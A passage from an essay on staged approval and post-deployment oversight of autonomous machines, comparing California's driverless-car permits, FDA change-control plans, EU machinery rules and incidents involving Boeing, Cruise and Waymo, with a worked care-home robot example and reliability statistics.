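Shared faults are harder to adjust for. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components meant to back each other up may depend on the same software, calibration, communication link or power supply. Robots in different homes can share these too. If every robot in the fleet freezes dangerously when the supplier's server fails, a thousand robots working through a week without a server failure provide no more evidence about this fault than one robot would. To find out what happens, the supplier has to cause the failure on purpose,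 in an empty room.

### Using earlier evidence once

Treating each update or site as completely new would be too pessimistic, since most of the robot stays the same. A home could count earlier hours at a discount. For example, if it counted each hour on older versions as half an hour, the record above would be worth:

500 + (0.5 × 2,500) = 1,750 hours

The upper limit would then be one injury per 583 hours. The home should set the discount before seeing the results, based on how much the update changed. A new voice for the robot might justify counting earlier hours almost in full, while a retrained movement model might justify counting none. Any injuries on older versions have to carry over too, or the supplier could erase a bad record by releasing an update.

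Insurers have a similar problem when they set a price for a driverless fleet entering a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) approaches it with credibility weighting, a long-established insurance method that combines a small local record with a larger one from elsewhere. The local record gets more weight as it grows. In its simplest form, a care home could estimate its spill rate as:

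Z × (rate in this home) + (1 − Z) × (rate in other homes), where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of trays delivered in this home, and k is the number at which both records count equally. Suppose k is 600 and the robot has spilled 4 of its first 200 trays, or 2%, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. Z is then 0.25, so the estimated spill rate for this home is about 0.9%. That is some reason for concern, but less than the 2% rate alone suggests.

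Evidence from before deployment can count as well. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher argues that the realistic question is how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence people already had, since nobody would put a car on the road without taking precautions first. Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate this. Suppose the force tests and safety case leave assessors 90% confident that the care-home robot injures someone only once in 100,000 hours. They think there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true rate is one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean hours, the chance of the dangerous rate falls to:

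(0.10 × e^(−3)) / (0.10 × e^(−3) + 0.90 × e^(−0.03)) ≈ 0.6%

The expected number of injuries in the next 300,000 hours is then about five, far below the upper limit of 300 implied by the clean record alone. But the result depends on the assessors' initial judgement. If they had initially put the chance of the dangerous rate at 50%, they would expect about 17 injuries after the same clean trial. The supplier shouldn't choose that initial probability.

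Assessors must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose their 90% confidence already took account of the first 1,000 clean hours. Only the other 2,000 are new, so the expected number of injuries rises from about five to between seven and eight. Assessors can easily make the same mistake with a safety case that cites simulations, if engineers tuned the simulator to match trials that are also counted separately. They can prevent this by listing the data behind each piece of evidence and recording which hours, tests and software versions they have already used.

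## Who grants permission, and on whose evidence

Nearly all the evidence at a gate comes from the company that wants to pass it. The supplier of the care-home robot runs the force tests, counts the spills and writes the safety case, and it loses a sale if the robot doesn't pass. A government agency can judge that evidence before the machine goes to work, or the law can allow the maker to judge it, with the agency stepping in only if something goes wrong. California's driverless-car permits are the most detailed example of the first approach. The second applies to American carmakers, most makers of machinery in Europe and companies selling humanoid robots in the US.

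### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates driverless cars under a 2012 law. It adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment that California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates from April 2025 to February 2026. A company that wants to run cars with nobody at the wheel needs three permits, in this order:

| Permit | Who supervises | Self-driven miles needed first | Fares |
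|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 with a test driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | No |
| Deployment | Remote staff | 50,000 more without a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | Only with a separate permission |

Heavy vehicles are those rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Their makers can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they send California the same reports. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase.

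California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the terms of the first two permits. Before a car goes on a public road, its maker must test it in controlled conditions that imitate each intended operating domain and decide for itself that the car is reasonably safe there. The application lists every vehicle and its software version and shows that the company could pay $5 million in damages. Test drivers need three years with a valid licence, no injury crash that was their fault, and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. These requirements are sensible, but a good driving record is weak evidence that someone will still be watching the road after months of uneventful shifts, and inattention was the problem in Tempe.

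Before it can remove the driver, the company must have driven the required miles throughout the operating domain. It reports the distance each car drove and the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. It must also keep a communication link to each car, publish instructions for police and fire crews, and have remote staff whom emergency officials can reach within 30 seconds. The company gives local authorities written notice of the roads, times and number of vehicles, but doesn't need their consent.

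With the third permit, the cars leave the testing programme. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker certifies that its cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the approved operating domain, and that it is satisfied from its own tests that they are safe. The DMV must give the public 30 days' notice before it approves a driverless service. Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date.

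The permits have most parts of a gate, including defined stages, required evidence and a decision-maker that can refuse. They are weaker on thresholds and exposure. A company must report its crashes, but the rules set no number that would automatically fail it. A larger fleet is also not among the seven changes that require a company to amend its deployment permit. A company that starts with 100 cars could therefore run 10,000 on the same streets without passing another gate, although the DMV can cut the fleet if it sees a danger.

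### What goes into the safety case

Since 50,000 miles can't establish a low injury rate, the DMV has to rely heavily on each company's safety case. The company must describe its evidence on five subjects: faulty parts, designs that are unsafe even when every part works, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The description must also cover 14 areas:

| Area | What the company describes |
|---|---|
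| 1. Use case | How it will use the cars, the expected fleet size and likely hazards |
| 2. Operating domain* | Where and when the cars can drive |
| 3. System design | How the main parts interact, leaving out trade secrets |
| 4. Vehicle integration | Changes to the original vehicle and their effect on its safety features |
| 5. Testing | How tests cover known and unknown dangers, and what happens after a failed test |
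| 6. Interaction with people | How the car communicates with people where safety depends on it |
| 7. Safety management | Policy, risk control and examples of incidents it has dealt with |
| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | Inspections, repairs and return to service |
| 9. Remote operations* | When remote staff step in, what they see, and average and maximum signal delays |
| 10. Incident response | Investigation, root causes and rehearsals |
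| 11. After a crash | Care for the people involved, and collection of data |
| 12. First responders* | How police and fire crews interact with the car safely |
| 13. Cybersecurity | Security goals and methods |
| 14. Misuse* | Guidance for passengers, and how the car reacts to misuse |

The four areas marked with an asterisk don't apply while a test driver is aboard. A company can leave out any other area it considers irrelevant, but it has to explain why.

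California's safety case requirement demands much more than the US government does. Covington, a law firm that advises the industry, notes that federal regulators have encouraged voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. The regulators don't approve or comment on these assessments, and companies have tended to send high-level narratives. Some commenters objected that California's version of a safety case was broader than the one in UL 4600, but the DMV kept it.

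However, the DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and may not see the full case with its test data. A regulator given such a description of the care-home robot might read that a lid survived 200 tipped cups without seeing the three trials the supplier excluded. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but whether it finds weaknesses will depend on how often it does so and whether its staff know which missing results to ask for.

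Companies also influenced what counts as evidence. Testers in California used to report disengagements, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself or its test driver took over. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department replaced these reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, after commenters argued that routine takeovers were weak evidence about safety. Their argument was reasonable, but companies now have to judge which takeovers followed a system failure, and a company that judges in its own favor will look safer. An outside assessor could check these judgments by watching recordings of a random sample of all takeovers.

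### How much risk is unreasonable

The DMV must approve a deployment application if it is complete and the company's testing satisfies the department that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules don't define unreasonable risk, so the standard for starting a service is less clear than the standard for stopping one in an emergency. The DMV can stop a service at once over an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

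Suppose a new company's cars would have three injury crashes per million miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.77 and Waymo's own cars have 0.67, so the new cars would be about 20% safer than human drivers but more than four times as dangerous as Waymo's. The word "unreasonable" allows the DMV to compare the new cars with human drivers, in which case it should approve them, or with the best available machine, in which case it should probably refuse.

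Even if the DMV chose a number, the required test miles would be too few to reliably distinguish the new company's cars from safer ones. Over 100,000 miles, the chance of having no injury crashes would be 74% for the new company's cars and 94% for cars as safe as Waymo's.

This is a fair argument for leaving the standard flexible, because a precise limit that nobody can measure would only look rigorous. But with a flexible standard, a company doesn't know what it has to prove, and a regulator under pressure can weaken the standard without anyone noticing. The DMV could avoid much of this by announcing what comparison it will use before it opens an application and publishing its reasons afterwards. A care home can do the same in one sentence, for example by stating that the robot may stay only if residents fall no more often at lunches with it than at lunches without it.

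### A separate permission to carry passengers

To charge for rides, a company with a DMV permit also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousines and other hired cars. The commission leaves driving safety to the DMV and asks for a passenger safety plan. The plan covers how riders, including those with disabilities, will find the right car, reach a person for help, and stay safe if someone hostile approaches.

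Commissioners vote on a company's first application. Staff can approve later changes, but they check only whether the revised plan meets the existing requirements. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four approvals:

| Service | Applied | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
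| Part of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

During the last review, staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Both questions are reasonable, and Waymo can't answer them with mileage figures.

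When two agencies split the decision, a problem can end up being neither agency's responsibility. San Diego's public transport agency protested against the latest expansion because it feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and it cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Commission staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road, and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. The local authority's formal role at the DMV is to receive a notice. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials again called for more control in November 2026, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar appeal from ride-hail workers and local officials.

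In an earlier filing against the 2023 approval, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, argued that the California Public Utilities Commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with the streets and had not investigated them. The approval survived a legal challenge, according to the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September.

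The commission has declined to give cities a veto, and the San Diego protest shows one reason why. The transport agency, which also regulates taxis, objected that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade. A city with a veto could block a safe service to protect a competitor. But someone can supply evidence without having the final say. The commission or the DMV could require a written answer to each local incident report before an expansion. In the care home, night staff shouldn't necessarily decide whether the robot stays, but whoever decides should have to read what the staff wrote about it.

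### When the maker declares its own product safe

Since the 1960s, US federal law has made carmakers responsible for certifying that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Self-certification works tolerably well for brakes and seat belts, because the standards describe tests that anyone can repeat. It works less well for driving software, because the standards were developed for vehicles with human drivers and don't include an equivalent driving test. The European Union requires type-approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, which means an authority examines the system before the maker can sell it.

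The EU also lets makers of most other machines assess their own products. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, they compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A notified body must assess a short list of riskier products, as it must for higher-class medical devices. The list includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body has to examine only the learning system that performs the safety function.

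The design of the care-home robot would determine whether this applies. If a simple, separate controller limits its speed and stops it when a scanner detects someone, no learned model performs a safety function, and the supplier could probably declare conformity itself. If the robot relies on a learned person detector to trigger the stop, the supplier may need a notified body. This is uncertain because the detector might not change while it is in use, and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a model that stays fixed between updates is "self-evolving".

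The rule gives makers a good reason to build the separate controller, which is safer anyway. But the learned model decides how to carry a pot of tea past a resident's shoulder, and a bad decision could scald her even at a legal speed. No outside assessor has to examine that decision unless the maker classifies it as a safety function.

No US federal agency approves a humanoid robot before a company sells it for housework. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous product already on the market, and companies must report serious defects to it. In workplaces, the employer must control the hazards. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for Neo, a home humanoid priced at $20,000 that a remote operator could guide through harder chores. A company selling such a robot decides for itself how much testing is enough, subject to the risk of lawsuits and any voluntary standards it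 adopts.

China is writing more of the rules in advance while also encouraging rapid adoption. In August 2026 it issued a draft plan for 100 humanoid standards, alongside a drive to put the robots to work. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or only recommended, so the number of standards is a poor guide to how strict the system will be. A single mandatory limit on contact force, checked by an independent laboratory, would protect a person standing next to a humanoid more than dozens of recommended standards for connectors and data formats. Deployment targets can also weaken a gate, because local officials who must report how many robots they put to work have a reason not to investigate failures.

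### What the decider didn't know

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how prior approval can come to resemble self-declaration. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each airliner design, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Some delegation is unavoidable because the FAA can't easily match the manufacturer's staff or knowledge.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In its first version, MCAS acted only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could make it move the tail repeatedly, by 2.5 degrees each time. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing sent to the FAA still gave the figure as 0.6 degrees. One MAX crashed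 in October 2018 and another in March 2019 after MCAS reacted to false sensor readings, and 346 people died in total.

In staged-gate terms, Boeing gave the software more authority without returning to the gate. The people who might have objected were poorly placed to do so. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did checks for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. Congress has since tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do its checks and required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

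The regulators had kept the decision for themselves with Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. The commission approved Cruise's paid service in San Francisco on 10 August 2023, the same day as Waymo's. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging, though they knew about it. The firm did not find that they had set out to mislead regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits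 on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the same year.

Under the current rules, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, but it first has to discover the misrepresentation. Deployed cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, which would not cover the dragging because it happened afterward. A care home's contract should require the robot to keep recording until someone has switched it off, and should give the home its own copy of the recording.

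A lawsuit against Figure raises the same problem in a case where no agency has to approve the product. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in November 2025. He alleges that one of its humanoids produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull in impact tests, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. According to the complaint, Figure showed investors a safety plan, cut it back after they invested, and fired him days after his most detailed warnings. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

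A complaint gives one side of a dispute and proves nothing by itself. Figure's later results from 30 homes don't resolve the dispute, because they measured chores completed rather than force. An independent laboratory could settle the factual question about force in a few days by repeating the impact tests. Because no gate required such tests, the public learned of the dispute from an employment lawsuit.

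### Whether prior approval is worth the delay

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments and the government grants a licence partly on the results. Supporters argue that it makes companies produce evidence that would otherwise not exist. California offers some support for this argument, because makers that could send federal regulators a high-level narrative now have to give the DMV their system failures, signal delays and test methods.

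Carpenter and Ezell list several pitfalls in regulating the most advanced AI models. Regulators may struggle to define the product or foresee its harms, the risks may spread beyond its users, and many organisations may share responsibility for it. With robots, some of the harms are easier to foresee, because engineers already know a good deal about crushing, scalding and falls. The other pitfalls still apply to the care-home robot. It is a slightly different product each month, the same update reaches every home, and one company may train the model while another builds the arms and a third installs the machine.

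The commission approved Cruise and Waymo on the same day. Waymo now has a far lower injury rate than human drivers, while Cruise lost its driverless permits 75 days after the approval. The evidence the two companies supplied didn't lead the commission to treat them differently. The permits were still useful, because the DMV could suspend them.

Critics say that approval delays machines that would save lives. In R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, Steven Greenhut complains of the state's slow and bureaucratic permitting. The cost of delay can be large once a machine has proved itself. If a delay kept Waymo from driving ten million miles that people drove instead, its own figures imply about 31 more vehicles in injury crashes:

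(3.77 − 0.67) × 10 = 31

That estimate assumes that Waymo's record would hold in the new areas and that its rides would replace car journeys, not bus trips. Even so, the 198-day passenger review in 2026 supports the critics' case, because the DMV had already approved the driving and the review did not test it. Waymo was responsible for about two months of the earlier wait, the time it took to apply after the DMV's approval.

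Some rules delay machines for no safety reason. Zoox, whose vehicle has no controls for a human driver, needed exemptions from inspections that covered windscreen wipers, mirrors and a speedometer. The commission's September proposal would end the need for exemptions where state and federal law don't require the equipment. But the case for removing such rules doesn't support faster approval for a machine without a track record. When Cruise applied, nobody could calculate how many injuries a delay would cause or prevent.

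A second objection is that approval favours large, established companies. The mileage rule does favour them, though less for cars than for trucks. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a company with 100 cars would finish 50,000 miles in five days, and one with five cars would need 100 days, which is tolerable. If each truck drives 500 miles a day, 50 trucks would finish the full million miles in 40 days, but five would need more than a year. A company that already tests elsewhere can also count up to 800,000 miles driven there toward the million.

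Yet truck developers welcomed the rules. Aurora, which already tested in Texas, told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that it was encouraged to see a regulatory path. Kodiak, another developer, said the rules provided clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. California had previously banned such vehicles from driving themselves on its roads, and an approval process can speed up deployment if the alternative is a ban.

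The California Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, consider the rules too weak and have vowed to challenge them in court. They had supported a bill against driverless heavy trucks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023 (Mishra, 2026). Their members' jobs are at stake, but they could still be right about the evidence. A million miles without an injury would rule out only injury-crash rates above one per 333,000 miles, and a loaded truck does far more damage than a car. The rules partly account for the greater danger from trucks by keeping heavy ones off most slow local roads and excluding loads such as bulk liquids.

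The unions' remedy, a driver in the cab, is less convincing than their criticism. The driver can deal with a burst tyre or a police officer, but would need testing with planted faults, like the care home's attendants, to serve as a fallback for the software.

The care home in the running example will probably have no agency to decide for it, so its purchase terms have to make the evidence less dependent on the supplier. The home's own assessor should choose some of the trials, and raw recordings should reach the home without passing through the supplier's sales team. The contract should also let the supplier's safety engineers contact the home directly if they think the robot is dangerous. A supplier determined to lie could still do so under these terms, but a refusal to accept them would give the home useful evidence before the robot starts work.

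## Updates, incidents and withdrawal after approval

If the care-home robot passes its gate in March, the supplier will have changed its software by April. The home will change too, as new residents arrive and staff rearrange the tables. The approval may also have been a mistake, if the tests missed a dangerous flaw. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the approval is still justified, and needs the power to withdraw part of it quickly.

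### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can ask FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. Congress wrote this option, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022, and FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the maker describes each intended change and sets out a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The maker also assesses the risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another. It then doesn't need to apply again to release any version that passes the agreed tests.

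If the maker of the invented care-home robot sold it to hand out tablets, part of the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model that recognises residents, using recordings from new homes |
| Tests | No wrong person in 3,000 identifications, using residents whose pictures were not in the training data |
| Update | One home for two weeks, then ten, with the old version ready to reinstall |
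| Risk | The new model might recognise faces better but notice an outstretched hand later |

The changes have to be specific enough to test, so "improve the model" wouldn't qualify. They also have to keep the device within its intended use. If the maker wanted the robot to help residents stand up, the maker would need to submit a new application, however well the retrained model performed.

The main advantage is that the maker commits to a threshold before it knows the results. To guard against one kind of drift, Congress also requires any company that later cites the robot as a predicate to compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, not a version the maker has since updated under the plan.

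The weaknesses are that FDA approves the plan without checking each result before release, and that the plan covers only the changes its maker foresaw. Because retraining can weaken existing skills, a plan for this robot would also have to include tests of the skills that the maker doesn't mean to change.

### Changes that need a new permit

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its deployment rules, lists seven changes that a driverless-car company can't make until the DMV approves an amended permit. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for the care home.

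| Change to the car's permit | Care-home equivalent |
|---|---|
| A different level of automation | Removing the attendant |
| A new type of road | Moving from the corridor to the dining room |
| A top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one | Raising the speed limit |
| A new geographic area | Starting work in another home |
| Removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather | Allowing hot drinks |
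| A new make or model of vehicle | Fitting the same software to a heavier robot |
| Different days or hours | Adding a night shift |

For each amendment, the maker of an ordinary car must describe an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. The minimum is 250,000 miles for heavy vehicles and 10,000 for low-speed ones. The law blog Inside Global Tech calls the requirement substantial. The requirement is easy to enforce because an inspector can see whether a car is on a freeway or a robot is in a dining room without understanding the software.

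The list's biggest omission is software. As the rules are worded, a company can replace its whole driving model without an amendment, but it must drive 25,000 test miles before adding a Sunday service. The speed rule would also let a company approved for 25 mph go up to 40 mph without an amendment, which would multiply the car's kinetic energy by about 2.6.

The rules require a company to certify that it will update its software as needed to improve safety, and they forbid it to let privately owned cars drive themselves until they have the latest such updates. This makes sense for urgent fixes, since waiting for a permit would leave a known danger on the road. But an update can also introduce a danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. On 22 September, a car running this software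 slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The dates suggest that the August release introduced the fault.

### Old tests and a way back

Software companies can already check every update with regression testing, in which they repeat old tests on the new version to check that it can still do what the previous one did. If it can't, they can reinstall the previous version, which is called rollback. For the care-home robot, the tests could include every failure that engineers have added to the simulation, such as a resident grabbing the tray.

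This is quick enough for monthly updates and needs no regulator. But learned models don't respond identically every time, so running each old case once isn't enough. If a new version has a 10% chance of repeating an old mistake, a single run will miss the mistake nine times in ten. The supplier needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

Regression tests also can't reveal a mistake that no robot has made before. Rollback works only if an earlier version was safe. It might have helped with the school-bus fault, if the August release did cause it, but it could not have helped with Waymo's trouble in freeway work zones, because that recall covered every car that could drive itself on freeways, with systems produced since March 2022. An old version can also reopen a security hole or be incompatible with a replacement sensor.

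A care home could combine the methods by sorting changes according to what they can affect:

| Change | Before it reaches residents |
|---|---|
| Security fix that doesn't touch movement | Regression tests, then one home for a day |
| Retrained movement model | Full regression tests, fixed minimum scores, then two weeks in one home |
| New room, task, speed, hours or hardware | A new gate |
| Urgent fix for a known danger | Short tests, with the robot confined to the service corridor until the full tests are complete |

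The supplier shouldn't decide alone which updates are minor, because it saves time whenever it classes a new movement model as a minor fix. The home's assessor could run the old and new versions on the same 500 recorded scenes and treat any large difference in the movements they choose as a reason for the longer tests.

### What to report and count

Tests before release will miss some faults, so the home also needs to know what the robot does at work. California has the most developed reporting rules for driverless vehicles, and they translate fairly easily:

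| Event | California, after deployment | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The federal crash report, with sensor data on request | Every contact with a person, and its force |
| Immobilised vehicle | Quarterly report | Every time staff had to move the robot, how long it was stuck and what it blocked |
| System failure | Quarterly report | Every fault that affected its work |
| Takeover | Only if a person in the driver's seat took over because of a system failure | Every intervention by an attendant or remote operator, with the reason |
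| Near miss | No regular report | Every approach within an agreed distance, from sensor records and staff reports |
| Exposure | Miles driven by each vehicle, quarterly | Hours by room, task and software version |

Incident totals depend on how regulators define an incident. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles defines an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself therefore doesn't count. When a stop counts, the company has to report how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

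When a driverless car passes through a row of cones without hitting anything or stopping, and nobody takes over, the event doesn't fit any of these categories well. Unless the company classes it as a system failure, the DMV has to learn of it another way. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. These powers help only if someone notices the first incident.

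Incomplete reporting can make a change for the better look like a change for the worse. If staff report only some near misses, then:

reported rate = true rate × share reported

Suppose an update halves the robot's near misses in the same month that the home replaces a two-page reporting form with a button on the wall. If staff now report three times the share of near misses they did before, the reported rate rises by half, and the home might reject a good update. It is more dangerous to believe the robot has stopped making mistakes when a tired night shift has just stopped filling in forms. Comparing staff reports with a random sample of the robot's own recordings would give a rough estimate of the share of near misses that staff don't report.

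Incident counts also mislead when they leave out exposure, such as hours of use or miles driven. A home with 12 near misses in 2,000 hours of robot use has a rate of 6 per 1,000 hours, while a home with three in 200 hours has a rate of 15, so the second home has the bigger problem despite its lower count. California avoids the crudest form of this error by collecting mileage. But the rule mentions only each vehicle's total, without separating freeways from city streets or one software version from another, so outsiders can't use these totals to calculate how often Waymo's cars go wrong per freeway mile.

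No country appears to have a comparable public register for humanoid or service robots that records both incidents and hours of use. Existing systems each cover only some incidents. American employers must report work injuries that put an employee in hospital, but that rule doesn't cover care-home residents. The FDA collects reports about medical devices, which would include the tablet robot but not the linen robot. Product-safety agencies receive reports of some serious defects, but usually not the product's hours of use. Three homes in three states could therefore each record one unexplained fall beside the same model of robot, and nobody would connect the reports. Until a register exists, buyers can require the supplier to send every customer the incident reports and operating hours from all sites.

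### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service shows how updates, incident reports and restrictions work together. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the next few months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves its response to closures |
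| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo halts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | All the driverless vehicles receive new software |
| Late July | Freeway service returns |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
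| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |

The recall report gives 25 June as the date Waymo began to resume freeway operations, a month earlier than the date in press accounts. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

Waymo found two causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards and steered the car between the cones. The update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its advance knowledge of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

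After the November incidents, the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars kept entering active zones where workers and equipment were present, despite earlier restrictions and fixes (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

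Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". This is hard to accept, because in work zones alone 16 cars made the mistake on four dates, with several cars making it on three of them. We would expect this pattern in a fleet that shares its software. A simple extra safeguard would therefore be to close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car gets into trouble there. California already requires companies to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes when emergency officials ask.

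Waymo's point about injuries deserves more weight, but 16 incursions are too few to show that the hazard is small. Suppose, for illustration, that one incursion in 50 seriously injures a road worker. The chance of 16 incursions without a serious injury would still be 72%:

0.98^16 ≈ 0.72

For the same reason, Waymo's good overall crash record, most of it from city streets, doesn't resolve the DMV's concern. A rare danger to people working on a freeway would hardly change its average crash rate until it had killed someone.

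The quiet months after the July return were also weak evidence that the fix had worked. In its first six months of public freeway service, Waymo had incursions on three dates, or about one every nine weeks. At that rate, a fleet with no fix at all would have about a one in five chance of getting through the 14 weeks from late July to early November without an incursion:

e^(−14/9) ≈ 0.21

This is a rough estimate because the amount of freeway driving changed over the year. The failure in November also came after two earlier rounds of fixes. Waymo's April measures addressed closures like those in Phoenix, but a month later cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way. A company can fix the cause of each incident without solving the general problem of recognising where people are working.

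The DMV halted only Waymo's driverless freeway service. Waymo still carries passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets, and Potter reports that it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to resume driverless freeway service, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. The DMV announced no timetable or threshold for reinstatement.

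The rules set a clearer minimum for adding freeways to a permit than for restoring them. Adding a new road type requires 25,000 test miles, while a company under restriction has to submit data that satisfies the DMV. Miles would be the wrong measure for restoring access, because a car can drive thousands of them without meeting a closure. The DMV could ask how many closures the cars had met with a specialist aboard, how varied they were, and how often the specialist had to intervene. As with the robot's trays, 299 closures in a row without a mistake would support a success rate above 99%. Even that might not be enough, because a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week and handled 99% of them correctly would still drive into ten each week.

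### Designing a rule for going back

A return rule has to specify the trigger, who acts, how fast, what the machine may still do, and what evidence is needed to restore the stage. These should be settled before an accident, because anyone deciding them afterward will be under pressure from whoever wants the machine working again.

The California DMV has a good set of measures short of a ban. It can cut the number of vehicles, the operating domain or the hours, or require a person in the car. A regulator that could only ban a service or leave it alone would probably hesitate longer. The DMV can impose these restrictions immediately in an emergency, and gives 30 days' notice in less urgent cases. After an emergency restriction, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile.

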